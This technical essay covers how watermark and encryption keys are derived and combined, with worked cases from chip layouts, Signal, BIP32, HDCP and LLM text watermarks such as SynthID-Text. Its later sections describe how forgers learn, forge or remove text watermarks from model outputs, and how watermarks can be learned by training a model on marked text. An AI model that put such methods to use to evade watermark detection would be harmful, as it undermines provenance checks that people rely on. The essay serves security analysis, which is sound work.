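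PDMarks, a watermark for computer chips, uses labelled derivation. The thing it protects is the layout, the detailed plan of where each component sits and how the wires run, which takes a design team a lot of work and which a thief can copy as a file. Kahng and Liu (2026), in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, place marks at three stages of the design:

- At the placement stage, the key determines the left-to-right order of certain neighbouring components.
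- At the clock stage, it determines whether certain clock buffers, which distribute the timing signal, drive an odd or an even number of storage elements.
- At the routing stage, it selects wires that then run against their layer's preferred direction less often than others do.

The owner has one 32-byte master key K and computes the key for stage s as

Kₛ = HMAC-SHA256(K, design identifier, nonce, s)

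HMAC-SHA256 is a widely used pseudorandom function, and the nonce is a new public random number that the owner draws each time they mark a design. The inputs for the three stage keys differ only in the last field. Kahng and Liu also prefix each field with its length. Otherwise, joining two different sets of fields could produce the same string, and therefore the same key.

The paper concludes that someone who knows which objects carry the mark at one stage learns nothing about the objects at the other stages. This follows from the assumption that HMAC-SHA256 is pseudorandom. In the experiments, Kahng and Liu checked each of eight marked layouts with 5,000 randomly generated wrong keys. These keys agreed with the placement and clock marks about half the time, as expected by chance, and never more than 74 per cent of the time, against nearly 100 per cent for the right key. The trials therefore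 show that an unrelated key doesn't set off the detector, but they didn't test whether an opponent with one genuine stage key could find another.

If a stage key leaks, the damage is limited to one version of one design, because the formula for the key includes the design identifier and the nonce. A thief with the placement key could find and disturb the placement marks, but the clock and routing marks would stay hidden. The acceptance rule requires two stages to pass, so the owner could still prove the layout was theirs. This works only if the layout has all three marks. Four of the eight test layouts have only two, because their manufacturing technology forbids wrong-way wiring, and both have to pass.

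A leak of K would expose every stage key in every design the owner had marked with it. It would also allow someone to decrypt a certificate that lists the exact placement and clock marks, since the certificate's key is derived from K too. Kahng and Liu present the reliance on a single secret as an advantage, which it is for storage.

### Chains of keys

Some systems need a new key every day or every minute. A one-way chain computes each key from the one before:

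Kₜ = H(Kₜ₋₁)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Someone who obtains the key for noon can apply H once to get the next key, again to get the one after, and so on indefinitely. They can't go back to the key for 11:59. A chain therefore has one of the two narrower properties that Kim's group defined and lacks the other. (Most cryptographers call the protection of earlier keys "forward secrecy". Kim's group use that name for the protection of later ones, and acknowledge that other papers often do the reverse.)

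*TimeMark* (Che, Du and Gao, 2026) uses a chain of keys to record when a language model wrote a text, as evidence for copyright disputes. The scheme divides time into windows of, for example, one minute, and the generator chooses its green lists with the key for the current window. In a dispute, the detector tries every key from the period in question and reports the window whose key fits. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and controls their use, holds all the past keys under a regulator's supervision. The provider is not allowed to keep them, so it can't backdate a new text.

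In an experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the detector tested each text with the correct key and four of its neighbours in the chain. It identified the right time for all 800 watermarked texts and assigned no time to any of the 800 unwatermarked ones. Neighbouring keys evidently leave quite different marks, even though each key determines the next. The texts were at least 945 tokens long, and Che and colleagues assume that users do not edit them.

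The chain protects only past keys. Che and colleagues require that a provider be unable to mark a text with any time other than the present, but their formula doesn't prevent marking it with a later time. Anyone who can read the current key can apply the public hash function once to get the next minute's key, or 1,440 times to get the key for the same minute tomorrow. The chain does prevent backdating, which is the more useful fraud in a dispute over who wrote something first. It helps less against ordinary forgery, because a thief who copies a single key can forge the mark for every later minute until someone restarts the chain from a new secret. The scheme's other main defence, a random string hidden in each text, makes it harder to learn the pattern by collecting outputs, but doesn't stop someone who has the key.

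Later keys are safe after a leak only if they are derived partly from something the thief doesn't know. The Double Ratchet, which the messaging app Signal uses, continually adds new secrets for this purpose. Trevor Perrin and Moxie Marlinspike published its specification, *The Double Ratchet Algorithm*, in 2016. For every message, each side uses a chain key to compute a message key and the next chain key. A leaked message key exposes only one message, because no other key is derived from it, but a leaked chain key exposes the later messages in that chain.

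To end the exposure, the two phones keep sending each other new public keys along with their messages. When a new one arrives, both phones compute a fresh shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method of agreeing on a secret over a public channel, and mix it into the derivation:

(new root key, new chain key) = KDF(old root key, fresh secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) serves as F here. If an intruder copies every key on a phone on Monday, and the phone draws a new random number on Tuesday that the intruder hasn't seen, the stolen keys no longer help once the owner and the other person have exchanged messages again. This works only if the intruder has lost access to the phone by the time it draws the number and hasn't tampered with the exchange.

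Kim and colleagues use fresh randomness for the same purpose in their group protocol. Each member contributes a secret random number to the group key. When someone joins, one existing member replaces their number, and when someone leaves, at least one remaining member does. The other members can keep theirs.

A watermark provider could add fresh randomness to its keys, as Signal does, more easily than two strangers can, because it controls both the generator and the detector. But it can't delete keys after use, as Signal does to keep old ones from a thief, because the detector needs them to recognise texts marked years ago that are still in circulation. TimeMark therefore keeps its whole history of keys, so their protection depends on the security module as well as the hash function.

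### A Bitcoin key that reveals its parent

Many Bitcoin wallets derive their keys according to BIP32 (*Hierarchical Deterministic Wallets*), a specification Pieter Wuille wrote in 2012. BIP32 uses a strong pseudorandom function and a distinct number for each key, but in one common mode a single leaked key can expose all its siblings.

A Bitcoin private key is a number k, which allows its owner to spend money. The matching public key is K = k·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and nobody has a practical way to work out k from K. A shop may want its web server to create a new receiving address for every customer without storing any key that can spend the money. BIP32 makes this possible by deriving child number i as follows:

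kᵢ = k + f(c, K, i) mod n

Kᵢ = K + f(c, K, i)·G

Here f is the left half of the output of HMAC-SHA512, c is a second value called the chain code, and n is a fixed public number. The server receives K and c, which together form the parent's extended public key. It can then compute f, and therefore every child's public key, without knowing any private key.

Someone who has the extended public key can compute f too. If they also obtain one child's private key, they can rearrange the first formula:

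k = kᵢ − f(c, K, i) mod n

Someone who has the extended public key and one child's private key can compute the parent's private key, and from that every other child's. For example, if the parent's private key is 40 and the wallet adds 25 to get a child key of 65, they can use the extended public key to compute the 25 and subtract it from 65 to find 40. The extended public key reveals no private key by itself, and a child's private key doesn't reveal the parent's without it. The danger comes from treating the extended public key as harmless, which its name encourages.

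HMAC-SHA512 works as intended throughout. The weakness arises because a child key is the parent key plus the function's output, and anyone with the extended public key knows all of the function's inputs. In the standard method, by contrast, the master key is a secret input and the derived key is the output itself.

Wuille's specification describes the weakness and provides an alternative called hardened derivation, in which f takes the private key k as an input instead of K. The server then can't compute f, and a leaked child key doesn't expose its parent or siblings. But the server also can no longer create new addresses by itself, which was the reason for the ordinary mode. The specification recommends hardened keys for the level that separates a user's accounts, so that a leak in one account can't spread to the others.

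### Forty device keys that reveal the central secret

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Any player must be able to agree on a key with any screen without contacting a central server. A central authority therefore keeps a secret table of 40 rows and 40 columns, filled with 56-bit numbers. It gives each device a public string of 40 bits, of which 20 are ones, and a list of 40 secret numbers. A player's secret numbers are the sum of the 20 rows of the table that match the ones in its public string, and a screen's are the sum of the matching columns. To agree on a key, each device adds up its own secret numbers at the positions where the other's public string has a one. All sums are modulo 2⁵⁶.

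A two-by-two table with rows (3, 5) and (4, 1) is enough to show why this works and how it fails.

| Device | Public string | Secret numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | 1 0 | 3, 5 |
| Player B | 0 1 | 4, 1 |
| Screen | 1 1 | 8, 5 |

Player A adds both its numbers, because the screen's string has two ones, and gets 8. The screen uses only its first number, because A's string has a one only in the first position, and also gets 8. Player B and the screen both get 5. But anyone who extracts the secret numbers from both players has the entire table and can make keys for any device.

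*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that anyone with the keys from 40 devices can compute the authority's secret within seconds, provided that adding and subtracting those devices' public strings can produce every other device's string. Anyone with the secret can listen in on any two devices, imitate any device, and create keys for devices that never existed and so wouldn't be on the authority's list of revoked devices.

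In September 2010, an unknown person published a table of this kind on the internet, and Intel confirmed that it produced working device keys. The public has never learned how that person obtained the table. The person may have calculated it from device keys or copied it from someone who had it.

HDCP shows why Kim's group wrote their definition for any combination of known keys. An opponent who has one player's secret numbers learns essentially nothing about another's, so testing keys in pairs would find no problem. The relation between the keys appears only when an opponent combines many of them. The authority had to distribute keys in millions of consumer products, so it could hardly expect fewer than 40 to leak.

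### Keys that share a server or a team

Keys with no mathematical relation can still be stolen together if one break-in reaches them all. Suppose a provider has three independently generated keys, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are unrelated, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. If all three are on one server, and the server has a 1 per cent chance of being broken into, the chance is one in a hundred.

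*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives general advice on limiting such damage. Its central principle is that losing any one key should expose as little data as possible. Barker and Barker recommend using different keys for different purposes, and limiting how much information each key protects and how long it stays in use. For example, one key might protect the data of only one person or a few people. They consider an undetected compromise the worst kind, and these limits help even then because they don't depend on anyone noticing the theft.

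Dividing data among many keys achieves little if the keys aren't kept separate. Organisations commonly encrypt their stored keys with another key, called a wrapping key. Anyone who obtains the wrapping key and the file of encrypted keys can recover every key in it, just as if the owner had computed them all from a master key. Inspecting how the owner generated the keys wouldn't reveal this dependence. Barker and Barker advise organisations to record which other keys each key protects, so that after a theft they can tell what else the thief may have.

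Backups create a similar problem, because each copy of a key is another place from which someone can steal it. Barker and Barker consider it prudent to keep copies of master keys and wrapping keys for as long as anyone may need the data, since losing the only copy can make the data unreadable. The risk is more concentrated in TimeMark's security module, where the oldest key is enough to compute all the others.

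Keys can also be linked through the people who handle them. Storing keys on three servers in three buildings does little to separate them if the same administrator can log in to all three. The NIST draft recommends that people never see keys in readable form, and that an organisation log every attempt to access a key, including failed ones. The logs help investigators establish when a key may have leaked and who could have been involved, and they discourage misuse by staff who know their access is recorded.

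The keys in a watermark stack are easier to separate at the detector than at the generator. The detector can test a finished text for one key at a time, so a provider could run each test on a different machine under a different team. The generator needs every key for each response it writes. A provider can keep the keys in separate security modules and have the generator request only the values it needs for each token, which stops an intruder from copying the keys. But an intruder who controls the generator can still request the same values from all the modules for as long as that control lasts.

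## Putting several watermark keys into one text

A language model picks each token only once, so several keys must all influence the same choice. The generator can add one bias per key to the model's scores, or adjust the probabilities once per key before it draws the token. The keys can be independent with either method, but their marks are harder to separate because they all depend on how much choice the model has at each point in the text.

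### A green list inside a green list

Nagatsuka, Morishita and Sogawa, three researchers at Hitachi, designed a two-key watermark so that a provider could still recognise its text after one key leaked. Their paper, *A Nested Watermark for Large Language Models*, extends the green-list method, in which a detector counts the tokens that come from a list the key favours. For each new token the generator does the following:

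1. It feeds the first key and one earlier token into a hash function, and uses the result to choose a first green list, which holds half the vocabulary.
2. It feeds the second key and a different earlier token into the function, and uses the result to choose a second green list, which holds half of the first.
3. It adds 1.5 to the model's raw score for every token on the first list, and another 2.5 if the token is also on the second.
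4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

Suppose the model gives four tokens equal probability. One is on both lists, one is on only the first list, and two are on neither. After step 3, the token on both lists has a probability of about 89 per cent, the token on only the first list has 7 per cent, and the other two have 1.6 per cent each.

The detector computes a separate z-score for each key. For the first key, this is the ordinary green-list score. For the second, if c₁ of the text's tokens are on the first list and c₂ of those are also on the second, it is

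z₂ = (c₂ − γc₁) / √(c₁γ(1 − γ))

where γ is one half. This formula ignores every token outside the first list and measures whether more than half of the rest are on the second. A detector needs both keys to compute z₂, because it has to know the first list before it can work out which half of it the second key favours.

Nagatsuka and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 prompts with the open model Llama-2-7b-chat, which wrote up to 300 tokens for each. The average z-scores were 10.3 for the first key and 7.9 for the second. In a 300-token text, these scores correspond to about 240 tokens from the first list, compared with 150 expected by chance, and about 181 of those 240 from the second list, compared with 120 expected by chance. With a z-score threshold of 4, the detector found the first mark in every marked text and missed the second in 1.2 per cent of them. In unmarked texts, it raised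 no false alarms for the first mark and raised one for the second in 0.1 per cent of texts.

Much of the first mark's strength comes from the second key. When the generator used only the first key, with the same bias of 1.5, the average z-score was 5.9 and the detector missed 10 per cent of the texts. Adding the second key raised that average to 10.3, because every token that the second key favours is also on the first key's list.

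GPT-4 also judged the writing to be worse with the two biases, preferring the unmarked text in 40.6 per cent of comparisons and the doubly marked text in 25.2 per cent. The doubly marked text did slightly better than text with a single watermark and a bias of 4, winning 35.4 per cent of comparisons and losing 30.9 per cent. Nagatsuka and colleagues suggest that this is because only a quarter of the vocabulary receives the full bias of 4, compared with half under the single watermark.

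They conclude that a provider can still identify its text if the first key leaks, but they did not test this against an attacker who uses a stolen key to try to forge or remove a watermark. Their experiments show that a detector with both keys can find the second watermark in the model's ordinary output.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for text, applies its keyed functions in successive rounds. With m rounds, the generator draws 2ᵐ candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and the same token can appear several times. In each round, a keyed function gives every remaining candidate a value of 0 or 1. The generator pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher value from each pair, breaking ties at random. It writes the one candidate that remains after m rounds.

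An example with two rounds and four candidates shows how this works. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and the model and the keyed functions give the following numbers.

| Token | Model's probability | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| salty | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| thin | 20% | 1 | 1 |

The generator draws "hot", "salty", "hot" and "thin". In round 1, "salty" beats the first "hot" and "thin" beats the second. In round 2, "thin" beats "salty", so the text continues "The soup was thin". A detector with the keys recomputes the two values for "thin" after "The soup was". Both are 1, so the average is 1. If a human writer had chosen "salty", the average would have been one half.

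One token proves nothing, so the detector averages the values over all T tokens and all m rounds:

score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ)

Here gₗ(xₜ) is the value that round l gives to token xₜ in its context. The average is close to one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

"Thin" could also have lost, for instance if all four draws had been "hot". Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give a formula for the effect of one round on a token's probability:

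p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − q)

where q is the total probability of all tokens with the value 1. In the example, q is 0.5 in round 1, and the probabilities of "hot", "salty" and "thin" become 25, 45 and 30 per cent. In round 2, q is 0.55 and they become about 36, 20 and 44 per cent. With these keyed values, "thin" therefore wins more than twice as often as the unmarked model would have chosen it.

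The formula also makes long tournaments practical. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would otherwise require the generator to draw more than a billion candidates for each token. The formula avoids this with an equivalent calculation on the probabilities. With the open model Gemma 7B, 30 rounds increased the time per token by only 0.57 per cent.

### Where the round keys come from

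The scheme from Dathathri's group has a single watermark key. The generator hashes the key with the preceding tokens to get a seed, then hashes the seed with the candidate token and the round number to get the candidate's value. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the same arrangement. The round number works like the public labels that separate keys derived from a master key, so one secret determines the values in every round.

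The released code has a separate key for each round. Google DeepMind describes the setting as a sequence of unique integers whose length determines the number of rounds, and Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 randomly generated numbers. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production language model, gives the corresponding formula:

gₗ(x) = hash(kₗ, context, x) mod 2

where kₗ is the key for round l. If a developer draws the integers at random, the round keys are independent. But a developer keeps them all in one configuration, as Google's *SynthID* documentation describes, and someone who copies it has the whole list.

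Dathathri and colleagues use many rounds to make the mark easier to detect, and the detector combines all the rounds into one score. In their main paper, they evaluate text quality, detection and speed, but they don't test against an opponent who knows some of the round keys.

### One watermark applied several times

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking*, extend the idea of successive rounds to other unbiased watermarks, which, like SynthID-Text, leave every token's probability unchanged on average over all possible keys. Let P be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let F be an unbiased watermark that adjusts them according to a key. The generator computes

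P₁ = F(P, k₁)

P₂ = F(P₁, k₂)

and so on up to Pₙ, from which it draws the token. It computes each kᵢ by hashing the preceding tokens with a secret key of its own. A generator could instead use one secret key with n different hash functions, but Wu and colleagues chose separate secrets.

The result is still unbiased, as they prove by working backwards from the last key. The final probabilities, averaged over kₙ, equal Pₙ₋₁, whatever Pₙ₋₁ is. Averaging over kₙ₋₁ then gives Pₙ₋₂, and repeating this leads back to P. The proof requires the keys to be independent of one another at each step.

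To detect the mark, the provider computes a score for each key and adds them up. Suppose that each key raises its score by the same amount μ in marked text, that each score varies by the same standard deviation σ, and that the variations are independent once the token is given. The sum then rises by nμ while its standard deviation grows only to σ√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is

√n · μ/σ

Four keys would make the signal twice as clear as one.

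Wu and colleagues warn that the assumption of independence can fail even with separate secrets. The generator uses the same secrets throughout a text, and the contexts it combines with them overlap or recur. As a result, the favoured sets of tokens can become correlated, and so can the scores for different keys, in which case an extra score adds less evidence than the formula predicts. To limit the effect, the generator stores the contexts it has used and leaves a token unmarked if its context has occurred before.

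The assumption that μ stays the same is also a problem, because each key has less effect when there are more of them. If every key favours half the vocabulary, five keys agree on only about one token in 32, and ten keys on about one in 1,000. At many points in a text, none of the tokens they agree on will be a sensible continuation. In a simplified model of this effect, Wu and colleagues find that the strength of the evidence is proportional to

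n · (εγ)²ⁿ

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that each key favours and ε is the factor by which it boosts those tokens. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 1.8, this comes to 0.81 for one key, reaches a maximum of about 1.74 with five, and falls back to 1.22 with ten.

The experiments show a similar rise and fall. For three existing watermarks, the table gives the share of marked 250-token texts that the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

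| Watermark | One key | More keys | Still more keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPmark (strength 0.3) | 32.2% | 66.8% (5 keys) | 63.2% (10 keys) |
| γ-reweight | 42.0% | 64.1% (5 keys) | 55.5% (10 keys) |
| MCMark | 90.4% | 91.7% (3 keys) | 91.4% (5 keys) |

Extra keys helped the two weaker watermarks a great deal and MCMark very little. SynthID-Text did not benefit from more than 20 rounds. The detector caught 88.6 per cent of texts with 20 rounds, 88.4 per cent with 30 and 87.6 per cent with 40. Wu and colleagues recommend three to five keys for their own method. In all their tests the detector has every key and no opponent has any, so the results don't show what would happen if an opponent learned one.

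### A limited supply of free choices

Entropy measures how much choice the model has at a given point. It is one bit if two tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. Every round of a tournament uses up some of this entropy.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, prove that an unbiased watermark can't increase entropy on average. Each possible key turns the model's probabilities into a different set, and these sets average to the original. The entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the separate entropies, so the marked sets have, on average, no more entropy than the original.

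For SynthID-Text, the loss is easy to calculate. The chance that the chosen token has the value 1 in a given round is, on average over keys,

3/4 − 1/4 · Σ p(x)²

where p(x) is the probability of token x before that round, and the sum is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. Take two tokens with a probability of 50 per cent each. The sum is 0.5, so round 1 produces a 1 in 62.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent in unmarked text. Half the time, the two tokens have the same value and their probabilities don't change. Otherwise the probabilities become 75 and 25 per cent, and the sum rises to 0.625. The average sum before round 2 is therefore 0.5625, which reduces the share of 1s to 60.9 per cent. In round 3 it is 59.7 per cent. If one token eventually becomes certain, the share falls to 50 per cent and later rounds leave no trace.

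A detector can allow for this by giving early rounds more weight. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes this weighted score as more accurate than the plain average. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that the two perform almost equally well, especially when the model has a lot of freedom. Weighting can't restore a signal that the generator had no room to embed.

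Chen and colleagues propose making each round weaker instead. They mix the marked probabilities with the original ones:

P′ = λ · F(P, k) + (1 − λ) · P

With λ = 0.8, a round that would have shifted two equally likely tokens to 75 and 25 per cent shifts them to 70 and 30. This weakens the first round's mark but leaves more randomness in the token choice for later rounds to use.

DiPmark, which has its own strength setting, shows the trade-off. With one key, the detector caught 40.4 per cent of 250-token texts from the open model Llama-3.2-3B at strength 0.5 and 38.6 per cent at strength 0.4. With five keys, it caught more at the weaker setting, 67.2 per cent compared with 64.1 per cent. For the two other watermarks, Chen and colleagues compared full strength with λ = 0.8, again at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

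| Watermark | Model | Full strength | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | Llama-3.2-3B | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | Mistral-7B | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| MCMark, 5 keys | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.8% | 93.7% |
| MCMark, 5 keys | Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 88.8% |

The gains are modest but consistent, though the largest depends partly on the number of rounds. On Mistral-7B, full-strength SynthID-Text had a detection rate of 85.5 per cent with 25 rounds, higher than with 30, so its best result is only about two points below the weaker version's. Chen and colleagues used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and they also did not test an opponent who knew one of the keys.

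### Independent keys with linked strengths

Cocktail, a watermark by Feng and colleagues, divides SynthID-Text's limited supply of 30 rounds between a robust mark and a fragile one, with independent keys. The robust mark depends on only one preceding token, so most of it survives editing. The fragile mark depends on all the preceding text, so changing a word near the beginning destroys nearly all of it. A text with only the robust mark probably came from the model and was altered afterwards.

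Feng and colleagues call the available entropy "a budget shared by the two signals". In one set of tests with the open model Llama-3.2-1B, they first gave each key 15 rounds. The detector then recognised 82.0 per cent of paraphrased texts by the robust mark, and it flagged 99.4 per cent of texts whose sentiment another model had reversed, because the fragile mark was missing. When they gave the robust key 24 rounds and the fragile key 6, recognition of paraphrased texts rose to 92.4 per cent and detection of reversed texts fell to 97.2 per cent. They report the same shift in all four settings, but with Gemma-3-4B on news text, recognition after paraphrasing peaked at 90.8 per cent with a split of 20 to 10 and then fell to 88.2 per cent.

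Giving each token to just one of the keys did not help. The detector could not determine which key had marked which token, so it had to test every token for both keys, and half the tokens in each test were noise. The average z-score of the robust mark fell from 9.4 to 6.1. Matching the original evidence would have taken roughly twice as much text.

Cocktail's two keys are independent, but the strengths of their marks are linked, because a round used for one key leaves less choice for the other. Encryption layers have no comparable limit, since an outer cipher can work at full strength on any ciphertext, however strong the inner cipher was. Feng and colleagues assume that the opponent knows how Cocktail works but has neither key, so their results do not cover a leaked key.

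The nested watermark can partly avoid this limit because it is biased. It can always add a larger bias, but this pushes the model further from the words it would have chosen and makes the writing worse.

### Earlier combinations of different marks

Some designers combined different kinds of marks before the recent work on repeated rounds. Nagatsuka and colleagues cite Duwak, a 2024 watermark that uses one key to alter the token probabilities and another to guide the random draw.

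Niess and Kern (2024), in *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models*, combined an ordinary green list with two stylistic features. The first is an acrostic, in which the generator favours a particular first letter for each new sentence. The second uses a psychological database that classifies about 40,000 words by sense or part of the body, such as smell or hand. The generator favours words from one category at a time, so it might prefer "smells funny" to "looks funny". The detector calculates how likely each of the three patterns would be by chance and multiplies the probabilities.

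Niess and Kern mainly wanted their watermark to survive paraphrasing. They had another language model replace words one at a time until at least 10 per cent of the text had changed. The detector then caught the following shares of the altered texts.

| Model and strength of the marks | Green list alone | All three marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strong | 49.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, strong | 54.1% | 95.8% |
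| Llama 3.1 8B, medium | 34.1% | 82.5% |
| Mistral 7B, medium | 23.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak | 29.0% | 44.9% |

The combination did best in every case, and the word categories contributed most of the gain. In the first row, the word categories alone reached 80.4 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for the acrostic. But these figures are based on a significance level of 5 per cent, far more lenient than the 1 in 10,000 that Wu's and Chen's groups used. Replacing a tenth of the words is also a milder attack than rewriting the whole text. The marks also made the model's writing less natural by a standard statistical measure.

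Niess and Kern did not test the loss of a key, and their scheme as published hardly has a secret key. They call the current letter and word category a "secret key", but the generator computes both by hashing the preceding text with SHA-256, a public function, and uses no stored secret. Anyone who knows the method can therefore compute them.

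## What a model's outputs reveal about its watermark key

A watermark tolerates much larger errors than a cipher, where one wrong bit in the key turns the decrypted text into nonsense. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each point, and someone who knows nothing about the key has estimated the green lists well enough to be right about 70 per cent of the tokens. If they write 200 tokens that they believe are green, about 140 will be, compared with 100 by chance. That gives a z-score of about 5.7, which passes a threshold of 4.

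### Watermark security as an estimation problem

Researchers recognised this in the 2000s, when watermarks mainly protected music, films and photographs against copying. Cox, Doërr and Furon explained the difference in *Watermarking is not cryptography* (2006). *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) quotes their main point, that the secret carrier (the hidden pattern that holds the mark) "does not need to be exactly disclosed" for someone to break the watermark.

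Researchers in watermark security treat each marked work as a noisy measurement of the same secret key. They measure how much one work reveals about the key, or how many works an opponent needs to estimate it usefully. In 2013, Patrick Bas and Teddy Furon proposed a related measure, the effective key length, for how hard it is for an opponent to access the hidden mark by any means. It can be much shorter than the actual key, because many slightly different keys may work almost as well as the right one.

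### The security ratio

Gesny and Giboulot apply this approach to diffusion models, which make an image by refining random noise step by step. The starting noise, called the seed, is a list of L random numbers. Seed-based watermarks hide the mark in those numbers, and the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the seed from the finished image.

In their scenario, a provider has one fixed key and gives each user a different hidden message. An opponent knows everything about the system except the key, and has collected some images that belong to another user. The opponent wants to make a new image that the detector attributes to that user. The security ratio η measures how many images this takes:

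ηL = the smallest N for which P(N) > 1/2ᴹ

M is the length in bits of the codeword, the string that encodes a user's message in the seed. P(N) is the probability that an opponent who has studied N marked images can make one that the detector reads as a chosen codeword. Blind guessing succeeds with probability 1/2ᴹ, so ηL is the number of images an opponent must study to do better than guessing.

The open model Sana, for example, uses a seed of 8,192 numbers for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, so a ratio of 1 would mean that an opponent needs 8,192 images. Gesny and Giboulot report a ratio of 1/L, where L is the length of the seed, for two well-known schemes, Gaussian Shading and watermarks based on pseudorandom codes. At that ratio an opponent needs one image for Sana, and also one for Z-Image Turbo, another model they use, which has a seed of 262,144 numbers.

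Both schemes use sound cryptography. Gaussian Shading encrypts the message before placing it in the seed, and a pseudorandom code produces codewords that look random to anyone without the key. But neither scheme hides where the codeword sits in the seed, so anyone who can estimate the seed can read the codeword. An opponent who only wants to pass as another user does not need to decrypt it.

Gesny and Giboulot's own scheme, SSB, uses the key to hide the carrier as well. In one version, the detector reads each bit by the same rule as Gaussian Shading. If the codeword is half as long as the seed, their formula gives this version a ratio of about 2.1, or about 17,000 images for Sana. With other settings, the ratio is infinite. That result applies only to the statistical method they analyse, which looks for unusual variation among the seeds. A different method might still work. Designers have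 to balance security against how much of the message survives editing and how closely the marked seeds resemble ordinary noise.

An opponent who passes the threshold in the definition may still be unable to forge reliably. With a 256-bit codeword, blind guessing succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts, so an opponent could do far better than guessing and still almost never succeed. For SSB, Gesny and Giboulot count security as broken once the images reveal a single component of the key. The difference between passing the threshold and forging reliably matters less for Gaussian Shading and pseudorandom codes, where one image reveals the whole codeword.

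Gesny and Giboulot assume a single key because they think several keys would make it hard to identify users. Any key yields some message from any image, so the provider wouldn't know which key to trust. This is less of a problem with a green-list detector, because it first tests whether a particular key's pattern is present.

### How often the same secret choice repeats

How much an observer can learn about a text watermark's key depends mainly on how often the generator reuses the same secret choice. Suppose the observer collects a million tokens from a model with a vocabulary of 50,000. If the watermark uses one fixed green list, all million tokens are evidence about that list. If the list depends on the preceding token, the observer has an average of 20 tokens of evidence about each list, though far more for lists that follow common words. If it depends on the four preceding tokens, most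 contexts outside stock phrases appear only once. A single appearance can't show whether the key favoured a token or the model would have produced it anyway.

In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) compared eight existing watermarks with their own, KeyedLex. KeyedLex has four secret green lists, and the grammar of the previous sentence determines which one the generator uses. Simulated forgers studied between 200 and 12,000 marked texts, depending on the method, and then wrote 200-token texts to test against the genuine detector. The detector's false-positive rate was 5 per cent, so a forger whose texts were accepted about 5 per cent of the time had learned nothing useful.

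The table shows the most successful forger's results for seven of the watermarks, with two open models. The last column shows how much the most damaging edit reduced the detector's ability to recognise marked text.

| Watermark | The secret choice depends on | Forgeries accepted, OPT-1.3B | Forgeries accepted, Mistral-7B | Signal lost to editing, OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (one fixed list) | 100% | 100% | 15% |
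| Green list, short context | One preceding token | 94% | 90% | 37% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87% | 94% | 25% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 56% | 53% |
| DiPmark | Several preceding tokens | 9% | 8% | 91% |
| SynthID-Text | Several preceding tokens | 6% | 9% | 66% |
| Green list, long context | Several preceding tokens | 5% | 7% | 93% |

Watermarks that use a fixed list differ clearly from those that use several preceding tokens in how much they reveal to forgers. However, the watermarks that revealed least lost most of their signal when someone edited the text. Carmona and colleagues conclude that each existing watermark they compared fails against either forgery or removal.

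They also suggest that a key is easier to learn if it changes more often, but their results don't fit that as a general rule. Repetition of the same secret choices explains the results better. The two ordinary green-list watermarks both change lists at every token, yet the detector accepted nearly all forgeries of one and almost none of the other. SemStamp, another watermark in the study, makes a new secret choice only once per sentence, but it chooses from few options, so the same choices keep recurring, and the detector accepted at least 96 per cent of forgeries.

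The KeyedLex result is harder to explain by repetition, because the scheme's four lists must recur constantly. It may be partly due to a strict detector. Even when Carmona and colleagues gave a forger the true lists, the detector accepted only 56 per cent of its texts on OPT-1.3B. When they changed the detector to read blocks of 20 tokens instead of whole sentences, acceptance of ordinary forgeries rose from 30 to 54 per cent. The acceptance rate therefore depends on both how much the forger has learned and how closely a text must match the pattern, so a low rate doesn't prove that the outputs reveal little.

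The low rates for watermarks with long contexts also apply only to the number of texts the forgers saw. A large provider's customers receive far more than 12,000 responses, and stock phrases will repeat among them. According to Carmona and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now watermark text with methods that depend on the last few tokens. Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement exactly how many its version uses. Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID-Text as Google released it, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions aren't public.

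### Training on text marked with two keys

An observer can also learn a watermark by training another language model on marked text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2 7B to generate 640,000 marked samples of 256 tokens each, then trained a second copy of the model on them. The second copy had no key and used no special procedure for choosing tokens, but its text often carried the watermark.

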